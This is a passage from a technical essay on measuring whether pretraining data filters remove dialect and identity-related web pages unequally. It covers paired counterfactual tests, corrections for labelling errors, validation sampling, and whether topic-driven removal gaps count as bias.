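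The 84% describes test scores, not removals, but it suggests that FineWeb-Edu's classifier works largely by choosing topics and formats. If so, it probably also removes some occupations' pages far more often than others'. It is harder to guess from the older results which occupations these are. FineWeb-Edu favours science, health and history, so its classifier might remove nurses' pages less often than the older classifiers did, and sports reporters' pages more often.

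An auditor could test a newer classifier with fairly little work. *AboutMe*'s data, role-tagging model and rebuilt quality filters are public, so the main task would be to score one page per site. Wettig and colleagues' format classifier could also extend the collection to self-descriptions whose addresses don't contain the English word "about", because it has separate categories for personal and organisational "about" pages and uses a page's text as well as its address.

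## Comparing paired texts that differ in one trait

Every method so far compares one set of texts with another, and the two sets differ in topic, length and genre as well as in demographic group. A counterfactual test avoids this by pairing each text with a variant that differs only in a group-related trait. The auditor runs the filter on both versions and counts the pairs in which it keeps one and removes the other. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) defines a model as counterfactually fair if it makes the same prediction for both versions.

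According to that paper, dialect bias grows when a model is given the two versions together. If the filter is a language model that rates pages, the auditor should therefore give it one version at a time, which is also how it would process pages from a crawl.

### Counting the pairs that change

Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 pairs, and the filter keeps 900 of the originals and 840 of the variants.

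| | Variant kept | Variant removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kept | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| Original removed | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The removal rates are 10% and 16%, a gap of 6 percentage points. The pairs in which the filter removed only one version give the same gap, since (70 − 10) ÷ 1,000 is also 6%. The other 920 pairs don't affect the gap because the filter treated both versions alike.

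McNemar's test checks whether the 80 changed pairs split more unevenly than chance would explain. If the trait had no systematic effect, each changed pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the expected split would be 40 to 40. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(70 − 10)² ÷ (70 + 10) = 3,600 ÷ 80 = 45

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so 45 is very strong evidence of a gap. If an auditor wrongly treated the originals and variants as two unrelated samples, the statistic would be about 16, and the 95% interval around the gap would be plus or minus 2.9 points instead of 1.7. Some pages are much more likely to fail a filter than others, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison.

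The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the gap. If the same 80 changes came from a million pairs, the statistic would still be 45, but the gap would be only 0.006 points. A gap of zero can also be misleading. If the filter removed only the variant in 100 pairs and only the original in another 100, the gap and the statistic would both be zero, even though changing the wording changed the outcome for one pair in five. Auditors should publish all four counts.

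The usual statistic is unreliable when few pairs change. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, switched to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 pairs changed. If only five pairs change and the filter removes the variant in all five, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance is 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.25%, which is not significant at the 5% level.

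### Ways to make pairs

The easiest method is to swap identity terms in a template. Ghimire ran the toxicity classifier from the earlier tweet test on the sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady", which scored 0.68. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raised the score to 0.90. A filter with a threshold of 0.70 would remove only the second sentence, while one with a threshold of 0.50 would remove both. The identity term therefore affects the classifier's score, but one sentence about a gun is little evidence of how many web pages this effect would change the outcome for.

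Swapping terms in real sentences gives the auditor more typical text, but a simple program will turn "Christian Dior" into "Muslim Dior" or describe a man as pregnant. A language model can adjust the rest of the sentence to fit, though it may also change words that should stay the same. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) reduces noise by discarding the variants about which the model being debiased is most uncertain, for example the worst 30%. This is reasonable for making training data, but in an audit it could remove the variants that the filter handles badly.

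To create pairs that differ in dialect, a program can apply grammatical rules, such as deleting "is" from "She is at the library studying". The auditor then knows exactly what changed. But the rules cover grammar better than vocabulary or tone, and the program may apply them more consistently than any speaker would.

People can also write the second version. The best-known collection, from 2020, pairs 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English versions written by crowd workers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues against using it for dialect audits that ask models to judge a writer, because the workers' instructions also included changing vocabulary and formality. If a worker replaces slang with formal words, a filter that prefers the result may be reacting to formality rather than dialect. This is a serious problem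 for audits of quality classifiers, because many of them favour formal writing in any dialect.

Language models have made much larger collections possible. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes one with 17,479 sets of texts, and Kim and colleagues made 23,080 pairs.

Which version comes first also matters. If the auditor starts with standard English, the dialect version is text that nobody posted, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that such text understates the effects of real dialect. If the auditor starts with dialect, that version is genuine, but finding the dialect texts reintroduces the dialect model's errors. The 17,479 sets start from TwitterAAE, whose labels come from that model.

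### Blocklists and classifiers

A counterfactual test on a blocklist shows only what an auditor could learn faster by reading the list. C4's list contains neither "gay" nor "straight", so swapping one for the other can't change any outcome, however many pairs the auditor tries. Deleting "is" to change a text's dialect can't change the outcome either, so the test would find no gap between dialects, although Dodge and colleagues found a large one with the same list.

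The two results are compatible because the paired test measures the direct effect of the trait with everything else held constant, while the corpus audit also includes the effect of other words that tend to appear on the same pages. Such words probably also explain the gap that Stranisci and colleagues found between sentences about women and those about men. A sexual term gets a sentence flagged whoever it is about, and swapping "woman" for "man" would leave the term in place.

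A paired test of a blocklist can find a gap in removal rates because rewriting the text added or removed a listed word. If a language model adds swearing whenever it is asked to write in a dialect, the blocklist will remove more of the dialect versions, and the gap will come from the model's added swearing rather than from the dialect.

The test is more useful on a classifier, because nobody can tell from thousands of learned weights how it will respond to a change of wording. The test measures how sensitive the classifier is to that change in those texts. If Ghimire's classifier scored the "Muslim" version higher than the "Christian" version in 95 of 100 varied sentences, the auditor would have good reason to attribute the difference to the word. Comparing different pages could not show this as directly.

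### Checking that the meaning survived

If the two texts in a pair differ in meaning, the filter may be right to treat them differently. Dialect pairs should therefore have the same meaning. Identity swaps are supposed to change who the sentence is about, but they must not change whether the text deserves removal.

An auditor can create paired texts by machine translation, as *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did with 17,495 tweets of at least ten words. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, translated each tweet into standard English and then translated the result back into African American English, so each set had an original, a standard version and a back-translation. Only 16 attempts failed. The model's safety filter blocked ten, five outputs contained an added explanation, and one was empty.

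The low failure rate shows only that the translator nearly always returned something usable. To check the content, the team compared the originals with the back-translations using BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. The average score was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. But this comparison leaves out the standard English version, which is the one an audit would use. If "where my damn phone" became "Where is my phone?" and was then translated back as "where my damn phone", the score would be perfect even though the standard version had lost "damn", the word most likely to trigger a toxicity filter.

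Three native speakers from the research team also judged 2,000 of the sets. In 91.3% of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the meaning had survived. This figure measures agreement, so it would include any translations that all three rejected. According to the paper, one answer dominated several of the questions. For this question it was presumably "equivalent", so most of the translations probably were good. Agreement was lowest, at 79.6%, on whether the back-translations sounded natural.

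The team's check on sentiment shows a deeper difficulty. A separate classifier labelled the originals and the standard versions as negative, neutral or positive.

| Original tweet | Standard version negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 7,268 | 848 | 357 |
| Neutral | 833 | 3,832 | 949 |
| Positive | 87 | 171 | 3,134 |

The classifier gave both versions the same label in 81% of the pairs, but it labeled 4,440 of the standard versions positive and only 3,392 of the originals. The translator may have made the tweets more cheerful, or the classifier may rate the dialect as less positive than it is. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. An auditor has the same problem when checking pairs with any model that might be biased against the dialect.

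To reduce this problem, the team counted only sets in which the model under test gave the original and the back-translation the same label, and in which the speakers found the back-translation natural. If a tweet keeps its label after being translated into standard English and back, the translation probably didn't change whatever determined the label. Across all the pairs, the six language models tested as sentiment classifiers gave the two dialects the same label 47% to 85% of the time. In the restricted sets the range was 53% to 87%, and at least four fifths of the disagreement remained for every model. An auditor could apply the same restriction to a filter's decisions, but it would still miss cases where translation removes a swear word and back-translation restores it.

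A high automatic similarity score is limited evidence that paired texts have the same meaning. Yang compared paired texts with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Rule-based conversions into five dialects all scored above 0.98 against their originals, the crowd workers' rewrites scored 0.92, and unrelated texts scored 0.41. But tweets with randomly swapped letters scored 0.96, higher than the human rewrites. A high score may therefore mean mainly that the conversion changed very little. For example, a rule that deletes one "is" will almost always score high.

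### Would anyone write the variant?

A variant can keep the original text's meaning and still not resemble anything a person would post. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tried to change only the features needed to signal a dialect and checked their drafts against linguistic descriptions. Their instruction in African American English contains the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which looks like an editing mistake. They acknowledge that their prompts may not match how native speakers write, and say their results concern signals of dialect rather than natural dialect.

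They used that one instruction with all 2,219 of their test prompts, so the thousands of responses are evidence about a single wording. Similarly, when an audit fills one template with many names or identities, the resulting pairs aren't independent. The auditor should resample whole templates, just as an auditor of web pages should resample whole sites.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to convert image prompts, and their two printed examples for African American English both change more than grammar. In one, the description of a boy's face changes from "bruised and exhausted" to "all bruised up and tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word. In the other, an "unmade bed" becomes an "unmade bed all messed up".

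To check its conversions, the team had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate every prompt back into standard English. The results differed negligibly from the originals on two toxicity scorers and a measure of meaning, which is good evidence that the basic content survived. But translation into standard English may well turn "tired as hell" back into "exhausted", so the check can't rule out that the dialect versions were ruder or more exaggerated than real speech. Native speakers would notice such differences more reliably.

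### From a sentence to a page

Most paired tests use single sentences or short posts, while a pretraining filter usually scores a whole page. If a classifier averages over words, changing five words alters a quarter of its input in a 20-word sentence but just over 1% in a 400-word page. A large effect on sentences could therefore almost disappear on pages. With a blocklist, however, one word can remove a page of any length.

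Where the paired texts differ can also matter. The FineWeb-Edu classifier takes at most 512 tokens at once. If the corpus builder gives it only the start of each page, a change further down cannot affect the score.

For dialect, the auditor should convert the entire page, since someone who writes in a dialect is unlikely to use it for only one sentence. The auditor could also convert a tenth, half and then all of the page to see how much dialect it takes to change the filter's decision. For identity terms, the auditor should swap each occurrence in real pages without adding or removing any, because pages differ in how often they use these terms. A page about a Muslim charity may use the word "Muslim" 20 times, while a news report may use it once.

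The choice of pages also affects the result, because only pages that score near the cutoff can switch between rejected and accepted. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia, scores rose on average, but only a small share of the pages went from rejected to accepted. For a sample of excellent textbooks, the filter's decisions might not change at all. To estimate a filter's effect on a corpus, the auditor needs to draw the original pages at random from the text that reaches that filter.

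### Results so far

No published audit seems to have run pretraining filters on pairs of texts that differ in dialect or in an identity term. Deas and colleagues tested 16 pretraining filters on unpaired texts. Yang measured perplexity on paired texts, but with large language models rather than filters.

The Wikipedia experiment is the closest to a demographic audit because it ran real filters on 100,000 pairs of web pages, though the pairs differed in style rather than a trait tied to a demographic group. Besides FineWeb-Edu's classifier, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested two from Nvidia, which accepted 5% and just over 7% of the pages only after rewriting. They don't report how many pages each classifier accepted only before rewriting, so readers can't calculate the net gap or McNemar's statistic. Still, the experiment shows that a paired audit of current filters is practical at this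 scale.

The evidence on dialect therefore comes from toxicity classifiers and similar safety filters. The best recent results are from Kim and colleagues, who converted 2,216 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless photo descriptions into five dialects and ran three text filters on them. NSFW-T is a small open classifier, LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, and OpenAI's moderation service scores text for several kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each filter flagged.

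| Filter | Prompts | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Harmless | 15.6 | 32.4 |
| NSFW-T | Harmful | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| LatentGuard | Harmless | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| LatentGuard | Harmful | 37.3 | 52.4 |
| OpenAI moderation | Harmful | 30.0 | 26.9 |

As a corpus filter, NSFW-T would have removed a net 403 more of the 2,400 harmless descriptions in African American English than in standard English. OpenAI's service would have removed slightly less of the harmful text in African American English than in standard English, so an auditor can't assume that every classifier penalises a dialect. A filter that penalises one dialect also may not penalise others. NSFW-T flagged 43.8% of the harmless descriptions in Chicano English, almost three times its rate for standard English, but its rate for Indian English was almost the same as for standard English, and its rate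 for Jamaican English was 7.5 points lower.

A filter might flag dialect only because the spelling is unusual. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until the typo versions differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by another model's measure of similarity. After subtracting the effect of typos, the largest remaining difference was 28.3 points, about the size of the whole increase for Chicano English. Unusual spelling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the biggest gaps. However, the typos don't control for added slang or swearing, so some of the effect may still come from how GPT-5.4 writes dialect.

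The team also retrained NSFW-T's architecture on equal amounts of all six varieties, which removed the penalty. This supports their view that the penalty comes from a shortage of dialect in the training data. But GPT-5.4 translated both the training and test prompts, so the classifier may have learned that model's version of each dialect better than the real one.

These filters screen short image prompts, and none of the large open corpora described earlier is reported to use them. The gap sizes probably won't carry over to web pages. Newer corpora often use classifiers that imitate a language model's ratings, so testing the language model that supplies the ratings would also help. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) used a suitable design, in which language models rated the toxicity of the same statements in several dialects. It measured how consistent the ratings were across dialects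 and how well they agreed with people's ratings.

Audits that use identity terms don't show how a filter treats dialect. Haq and Saldías gave two chatbot models the same tasks, either with a statement such as "I'm Black Male" or with the instruction written in dialect. Naming the group made the models refuse more often for Black users, while writing in dialect almost eliminated refusals. Chatbots aren't corpus filters, but a classifier could also react in opposite directions to a group's name and its way of writing, and an auditor who tested only one would miss the effect of the other.

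## How labelling errors change the measured gap

An auditor who sorts web pages into groups will misclassify some of them. The dialect labels used to calculate the best-known removal rates appear to be wrong more often than right, so the real rates could be almost anything.

### False matches

Take 1,000 pages that the dialect model labels as African American English, of which C4's blocklist removes 420, matching the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported. If the label's precision is 0.4, then 400 of the pages really are in the dialect and 600 are false matches. The 420 removals are some mixture of the two:

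observed rate = precision × true rate + (1 − precision) × false matches' rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = [observed rate − (1 − precision) × false matches' rate] ÷ precision

The answer depends heavily on how often the blocklist removes the false matches, which nobody has measured.

| Removal rate of false matches | False matches removed (of 600) | Dialect pages removed (of 400) | True rate |
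|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2%, as for White-aligned English | 37 | 383 | 96% |
| 42% | 252 | 168 | 42% |
| 50% | 300 | 120 | 30% |
| 70% | 420 | 0 | 0% |

The 6.2% is probably too low for the false matches, because they include lists of rap songs, which are more likely than an average page to contain a listed word. Unless their removal rate is measured, the observed 42% is compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%. Better labels would narrow that range to between 27.5% and 52.5% at a precision of 0.8, and to between about 36% and 47% at 0.9.

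The 0.4 is rounded from 0.42, the precision that Deas and colleagues found when native speakers checked pages scoring at least 0.5. It measures the share of pages with features of the dialect, not the share written by people who speak it. For pages by native speakers, the precision may be only about 0.2. If so, the 6.2% assumption is impossible, because it would require 370 removals from only 200 pages. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. With Deas and colleagues' removal rate of 37% and the unrounded precision, the 96% in the table becomes 80%.

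### Checking removed and kept pages separately

An auditor can avoid guessing by measuring the label's precision separately among the labelled pages that the filter removed and those it kept. Here are two possible results for the same 1,000 pages.

| | Precision 0.30 among removed pages, 0.45 among kept | Precision 0.45 among removed pages, 0.30 among kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect pages among the 420 removed | 126 | 189 |
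| Dialect pages among the 580 kept | 261 | 174 |
| True removal rate | 126 ÷ 387 = 33% | 189 ÷ 363 = 52% |

The overall precision is 39% in one column and 36% in the other, so an auditor who measured only overall precision would see almost no difference between two situations in which the true rates are 19 points apart.

The same correction can be written with odds, the number of pages removed for each page kept:

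true odds = observed odds × (precision among removed pages ÷ precision among kept pages)

Labelling errors bias the observed removal rate only through the ratio of the label's precision among removed pages to its precision among kept pages. If the two precisions are equal, the observed rate is correct for the real dialect pages with that label, even if nine labels in ten are wrong. A fairly precise label can still give the wrong rate if its errors are concentrated in either the removed or the kept pages.

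Deas and colleagues found a higher share of dialect in their small sample of removed pages, which would put the true rate above the observed one.

### Rare groups

High precision is hard to achieve for a rare group, because even a tiny error rate on everyone else's pages produces many false matches. Suppose a corpus has a million pages and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, belong to a group. If a labelling method finds all 1,000 but also wrongly includes 0.1% of the other 999,000, it produces 999 false matches, so about half the pages it assigns to the group don't belong there. If it finds only 700 of the group's pages and produces the same number of false matches, its precision falls to 41%.

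Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula:

precision = x × r ÷ [x × r + (1 − x) × f]

Here x is the group's share of the corpus, r is the label's recall, and f is the false-positive rate (the share of all other pages that get the label).

Researchers at Google built a language identifier covering 224 languages while trying to collect web text in hundreds of languages. Its median F1 on a test set was 96.8. When they ran identifiers of this kind on a crawl and asked fluent speakers to judge the results for a selection of languages, the median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%. Unlike the web, the test set was roughly balanced between languages. In their worked example, 10,000 of 100 billion web pages are in the target language, and the identifier has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It finds 9,900 of the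 right pages along with about 10 million wrong ones, a precision of just under 0.1%.

*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for building multilingual corpora, repeats the warning that precision on a balanced test doesn't carry over to a crawl. This applies to dialect detectors too. The older grammar detector's results for the zero copula in De Timmerman and colleagues' interviews imply a false-positive rate of about 12%. If only 1% of web pages had a zero copula and the detector's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 72% to about 6%.

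The problem is worst when a rare variety closely resembles a common one. Caswell and colleagues' crawl for Nigerian Pidgin picked up ordinary English product descriptions, and African American English is even closer to the English that surrounds it. The errors also tend to cluster. Half of the supposed Oromo text was English sentences that used "essay" at least three times, because the word's letter sequences are common in Oromo. The dialect model similarly mislabels lists of rappers' names.

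One remedy is to keep only text with at least one distinctive word, such as "wetin", which is common in Nigerian Pidgin and absent from English. This can work well for building a corpus but is risky in an audit. The pages with the most distinctive vocabulary may also be the most informal, and a filter may remove them at a higher rate than the group's other pages. The auditor would then have precise labels but an unrepresentative sample of the group.

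### Missed members

Correcting for false matches gives the removal rate for the group's pages that got the label. The rate for the whole group also depends on the pages that didn't:

group's rate = recall × found pages' rate + (1 − recall) × missed pages' rate

In a large corpus, the dialect pages a model misses can easily outnumber the ones it finds. C4 had roughly 390 million White-aligned pages before the blocklist. If one in a thousand of these was in African American English, perhaps because the author used the dialect's grammar with standard spelling, the model missed 390,000 dialect pages. At a precision of 0.4, it correctly identified about 180,000. Suppose the blocklist removed 50% of the identified pages but only 10% of the missed ones, which would contain less slang. The removal rate for all the dialect pages would then be 23%, about half of the 42% that the audit reported.

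These 390,000 pages would barely affect the White-aligned removal rate, since they are 0.1% of that group. Almost all the uncertainty about the gap is therefore in the rare dialect's removal rate.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived the combined effect of false matches and missed members. For a single group, their result simplifies to:

observed rate − group's rate = (1 − precision) × (false matches' rate − found pages' rate) + (1 − recall) × (found pages' rate − missed pages' rate)

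In the example, the observed removal rate is 42%, which implies that the blocklist removed about 37% of the false matches. Including the false matches lowers the observed rate by 8 points, and leaving out the missed pages raises it by 27, so the observed rate is 19 points too high. The two errors can also cancel out, so a removal rate can be accurate even when the labels are poor.

### Errors that follow the filter's cues

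Labelling errors unrelated to the filter make the measured gap smaller, because each labelled group then includes some members of the other. The 96% figure is based on the assumption that all of the dialect model's false matches are errors of this kind, so the blocklist would remove them at nearly the White-aligned rate.

The assumption fails when the labelling model and the filter respond to the same words. Labelling errors can then create a false gap or hide a real one. For example, suppose a corpus has 1,000 dialect pages and 99,000 others, and a filter removes 10% of the others. The model correctly labels 600 of the dialect pages but also labels 900 of the others as dialect.

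| | No real gap | Real gap |
|---|---|---|
| True removal rate of dialect pages | 10% | 25% |
| True removal rate of other pages | 10% | 10% |
| Found dialect pages removed | 60 of 600 | 150 of 600 |
| False matches removed | 540 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Measured rate, labelled pages | 40% | 10% |
| Measured rate, all other pages | 9.5% | 10.2% |

In the "no real gap" column, the false matches could be explicit lyrics and download pages, which get the dialect label because of their slang and are removed because of their swearing. The audit then reports a gap of 30 points when the real gap is zero. In the "real gap" column, the false matches could be encyclopaedia articles about rappers, all of which a quality classifier keeps. The audit then misses a real gap of 15 points.

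The measured rates in the "no real gap" column look much like the published ones for C4, so the published rates can't rule out that labelling errors alone produced C4's gap. The higher share of dialect among the removed pages in Deas and colleagues' sample is some evidence that the gap is real.

Chen and colleagues show the same mechanism with a bank. In their example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The bank approves every loan in the rich neighbourhood and none in the poor one, so it approves 70% of A's applications and 30% of B's, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood finds approval rates of 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 points. In another example, the bank favours B within each neighbourhood but still approves more loans in the rich one. The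 true gap is 10 points, and the auditor measures 46.

### Methods from lending

Lending regulators have faced this problem for years. US law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for car loans and credit cards, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method to support its case against Ally Bank, which ended in a $98 million settlement.

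Mortgages are an exception because lenders record applicants' race, so researchers can compare estimates with the true figures. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, with the racial mix of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. When they assigned applicants to a race only if that race's share of the tract's population exceeded a threshold, they overestimated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Higher thresholds tended to increase the overestimate. At a threshold of 0.9, they also had to exclude 63% of applicants as unclassified.

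They then tried weighting, counting an applicant from a tract that is 30% Black as 0.3 of a Black applicant. This underestimated the gaps, because in most tracts white applicants did better than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and the weights can't reflect differences within a tract.

An auditor shouldn't use the dialect model's scores as weights in this way. A page that scores 0.95 would count as 0.95 of a dialect page, but the native speakers found dialect features in only 23% of the pages that scored 0.9 or more. The auditor could replace each score with the precision measured for that score band. The estimate would still be exact only if the filter removed dialect pages and false matches with the same score at equal rates. Measuring precision separately among removed and kept pages avoids the need for equal rates, because all the pages in each set had the same outcome.

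Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, asked what an auditor can learn with no such check. Their auditor has one dataset with outcomes and proxies, and another with proxies and group membership, but never sees outcomes and membership together. They proved that the gap can't be calculated from these datasets, however large, unless the proxy predicts either membership or the outcome perfectly or the auditor adds further assumptions. The data only give a range. For each value of the proxy, the share of cases that are both in the group and removed satisfies:

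max(0, precision + observed rate − 1) ≤ share in the group and removed ≤ min(precision, observed rate)

For C4's dialect labels, with a precision of 0.4 and an observed removal rate of 0.42, the share of labelled documents that are both correctly labelled and removed is between 0 and 0.4. Dividing by the 0.4 that are correctly labelled gives a true removal rate between 0% and 100%.

A proxy that separates good labels from bad ones would narrow the range of possible values for the group's true removal rate. Suppose a filter removes 42% of 1,000 pages labelled as belonging to the group, but only half of the 1,000 really do. The true removal rate could be anything from 0% to 84%. Now suppose the auditor can use the proxy to divide the pages into 500 with a label precision of 0.9 and 500 with a precision of 0.1, and the filter removes 42% of each half. Between 160 and 210 of the pages removed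 from the high-precision half belong to the group, and at most 50 of those removed from the other half do. The filter has therefore removed between 160 and 260 of the group's 500 pages, or 32% to 52%.

Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as the proxy. The ranges all contained the true gap, but they were so wide that they also included zero. In a study of doses of the drug warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better, and the ranges were narrow.

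Researchers can get a single answer by making an assumption that the data can't test. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, place and other recorded traits. On North Carolina voter records, their correction reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. For web pages, an auditor would need a sign of dialect that is unrelated to removal among pages in that dialect, and it is hard to think of one. Even the spelling "iont", which isn't a swear word, probably signals informal writing, and informal pages contain more swearing.

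One successful check does not show that a proxy works in general. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) used a proxy to estimate racial differences in income and compared the estimates with differences based on recorded race. In the comparison the data could measure best, the estimate was 0.034, give or take 0.017, and the true figure was 0.028. The paper still presents this as a cautionary case because nothing guaranteed that the method's assumptions held.

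### A validation sample

An auditor can settle most of this by having people read a sample of pages. The sample should come from the text that reached the filter, with separate random draws from the labelled pages it removed and those it kept. The table shows how closely different sample sizes would estimate a true removal rate of 52%, using the precisions of 0.45 and 0.30 from the earlier example.

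| Removed pages read | Kept pages read | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 43% to 61% |
| 400 | 400 | 47% to 57% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 49% to 55% |

Reading 400 of each is a reasonable target, since it would easily distinguish a true rate of 52% from one of 33%. The auditor needs to read more if many of the pages come from the same few websites.

Within each draw, every page should have an equal chance of selection, whatever its score. Deas and colleagues oversampled high-scoring pages, then weighted the results to match the corpus. About 70% of the weight fell on the roughly 105 texts that scored between 0.5 and 0.6. By a rough calculation, their 1,054 texts measure the overall precision about as well as 200 chosen at random, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

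The readers should be native speakers of the dialect, preferably from several regions, since the dialect varies. They should not know a page's score or whether the filter removed it. They will still see any swearing, and if it makes them more likely to label a page as dialect, their errors will be correlated with the filter's cues, as the model's are. The auditor can test for this by giving some readers copies with the listed words blanked out.

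Two people should read every page, with a third to settle disagreements. In Deas and colleagues' study, all three annotators read the same 50 texts, but most of the other texts had only one reader. Readers should answer four separate questions: whether the page has features of the dialect, whether a native speaker probably wrote it, whether a person wrote it at all, and what kind of page it is. The auditor can then calculate a removal rate for each definition of the group and leave out song lyrics if necessary.

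Reading 800 pages twice, at two minutes a page, takes about 53 hours and would cost only $1,200 at the $22.50 an hour that Deas and colleagues paid. Checks of a similar size already exist. Caswell and colleagues had people judge 100 to 1,000 sentences for each language and filtering method, and *AboutMe* checked its country labels on 200 pages. Neither split its sample by whether a pretraining filter had removed the page, which is needed to correct a removal rate for labelling errors.

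Finding the missed pages is much harder. If one in a thousand White-aligned pages is in the dialect, someone reading 3,000 of them at random would expect to find three and would have a 5% chance of finding none. It is more efficient to read pages that are more likely to be misses, such as those with a mid-range dialect score or those that a grammar detector flags, and to weight each by the number of pages it represents. A few hundred pages from each of these sources, split between removed and kept, would at least show whether the filter treats missed pages differently from found ones. If the auditor can't do this, the removal rate applies only to the dialect pages that the model can detect, and the auditor should say so.

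## When a removal gap is evidence of harm

A removal gap that remains after correcting for labelling errors still measures only missing pages. To show that it harms a group, an auditor also needs to know why the filter removed the pages, whether they belonged in the corpus, and whether a model trained without them works worse for that group.

### Direct and indirect effects

A filter can produce a gap along two paths:

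- Direct: group → dialect or identity words → removal
- Indirect: group → topic, genre or length → removal

A toxicity classifier that gives a sentence a higher score because it contains the word "gay" has a direct effect. A quality classifier that rejects nearly all song lyrics, including those in standard English, has an indirect effect on African American English if lyrics make up a larger share of the dialect's pages than of other pages.

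*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* describes two ways a toxicity classifier can acquire a direct effect. Annotation bias occurs when crowdworkers who don't know African American English label harmless text in it as toxic. Sampling bias can occur even if every label is right, because many toxic comments attack minorities and so contain words for them. Having speakers of the dialect relabel the comments would help with the first problem, but the second calls for more harmless examples that contain those words.

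The two paths can be hard to separate. C4's blocklist includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. An auditor who counts vocabulary as part of the dialect would call the resulting removals a direct effect, while one who defines the dialect by its grammar would call them indirect.

Auditors often try to isolate the direct effect by comparing only pages of the same topic or genre. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages in a dialect and 1,000 in standard English.

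| | Dialect | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics removed | 330 of 600 (55%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Forum posts removed | 60 of 400 (15%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All pages removed | 390 of 1,000 (39%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The total gap is 25 percentage points, but within each genre it is 5. If the standard English pages had the dialect's mix of genres, the filter would remove 34% of them (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%). Genre therefore accounts for 20 of the 25 points. The other 5 could be a direct effect or come from a difference the auditor didn't control for, such as length.

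The 5-point figure measures how differently the filter treats dialect and standard English within a genre. *AboutMe* made a similar comparison with a regression that held topic and length constant. A developer who wants to repair the classifier needs the 5-point figure. But it doesn't show how much more of the dialect the corpus loses overall, so anyone who wants to know how much dialect the model will train on needs the 25-point figure.

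Controlling for topic can also hide a direct effect of dialect. Topic labels usually come from a page's vocabulary, so a clustering program may put most of the dialect's pages in a cluster of their own. The auditor then has almost no standard English pages in that cluster to compare them with, and the regression attributes their removal to topic rather than dialect.

### Whether a topic-driven gap is bias

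People who don't count a topic-driven gap as bias can point out that the filter would have removed the same page whoever wrote it. Groups write about different things, so almost any filter that prefers some topics will remove one group's pages more often than another's. Corpus builders also have good reasons to exclude some topics. Stranisci and Hardmeier found many pornographic actors among the women whose mentions the filters removed. They accept that removing this material isn't necessarily bad, even though it leaves some very specific categories of people less represented.

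The opposing argument is that a model can't learn from a missing page, whatever the reason for its removal. A filter's preference for certain topics also results from someone's choices. For example, the classifier rebuilt from the description of GPT-3's filter scored opinion pieces about the 2016 election far above those about food because of the texts OpenAI had picked as examples of good text.

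Much of this disagreement depends on whether the preference is useful enough to justify the loss, which researchers can test. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) applied a quality classifier to C4 at several cutoffs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of the text improved question answering by an average of 2.5%, while removing 54% improved it by only 0.7%. The stricter filter would remove far more of the text from low-scoring groups for no clear extra benefit, although the difference between the two results is uncertain because each comes from a single training run.

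*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) further weakens the case for strict filters. It compared models trained on unfiltered web text with models trained on filtered versions of the same text. The larger models eventually predicted text better when they trained on the unfiltered text, and the larger the model, the earlier this happened. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better with the unfiltered text than with most of the filtered versions. A developer with little computing power therefore still gains from filtering, but one with enough may be accepting a topic-driven gap without getting a better model.

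### Whether the text should have stayed

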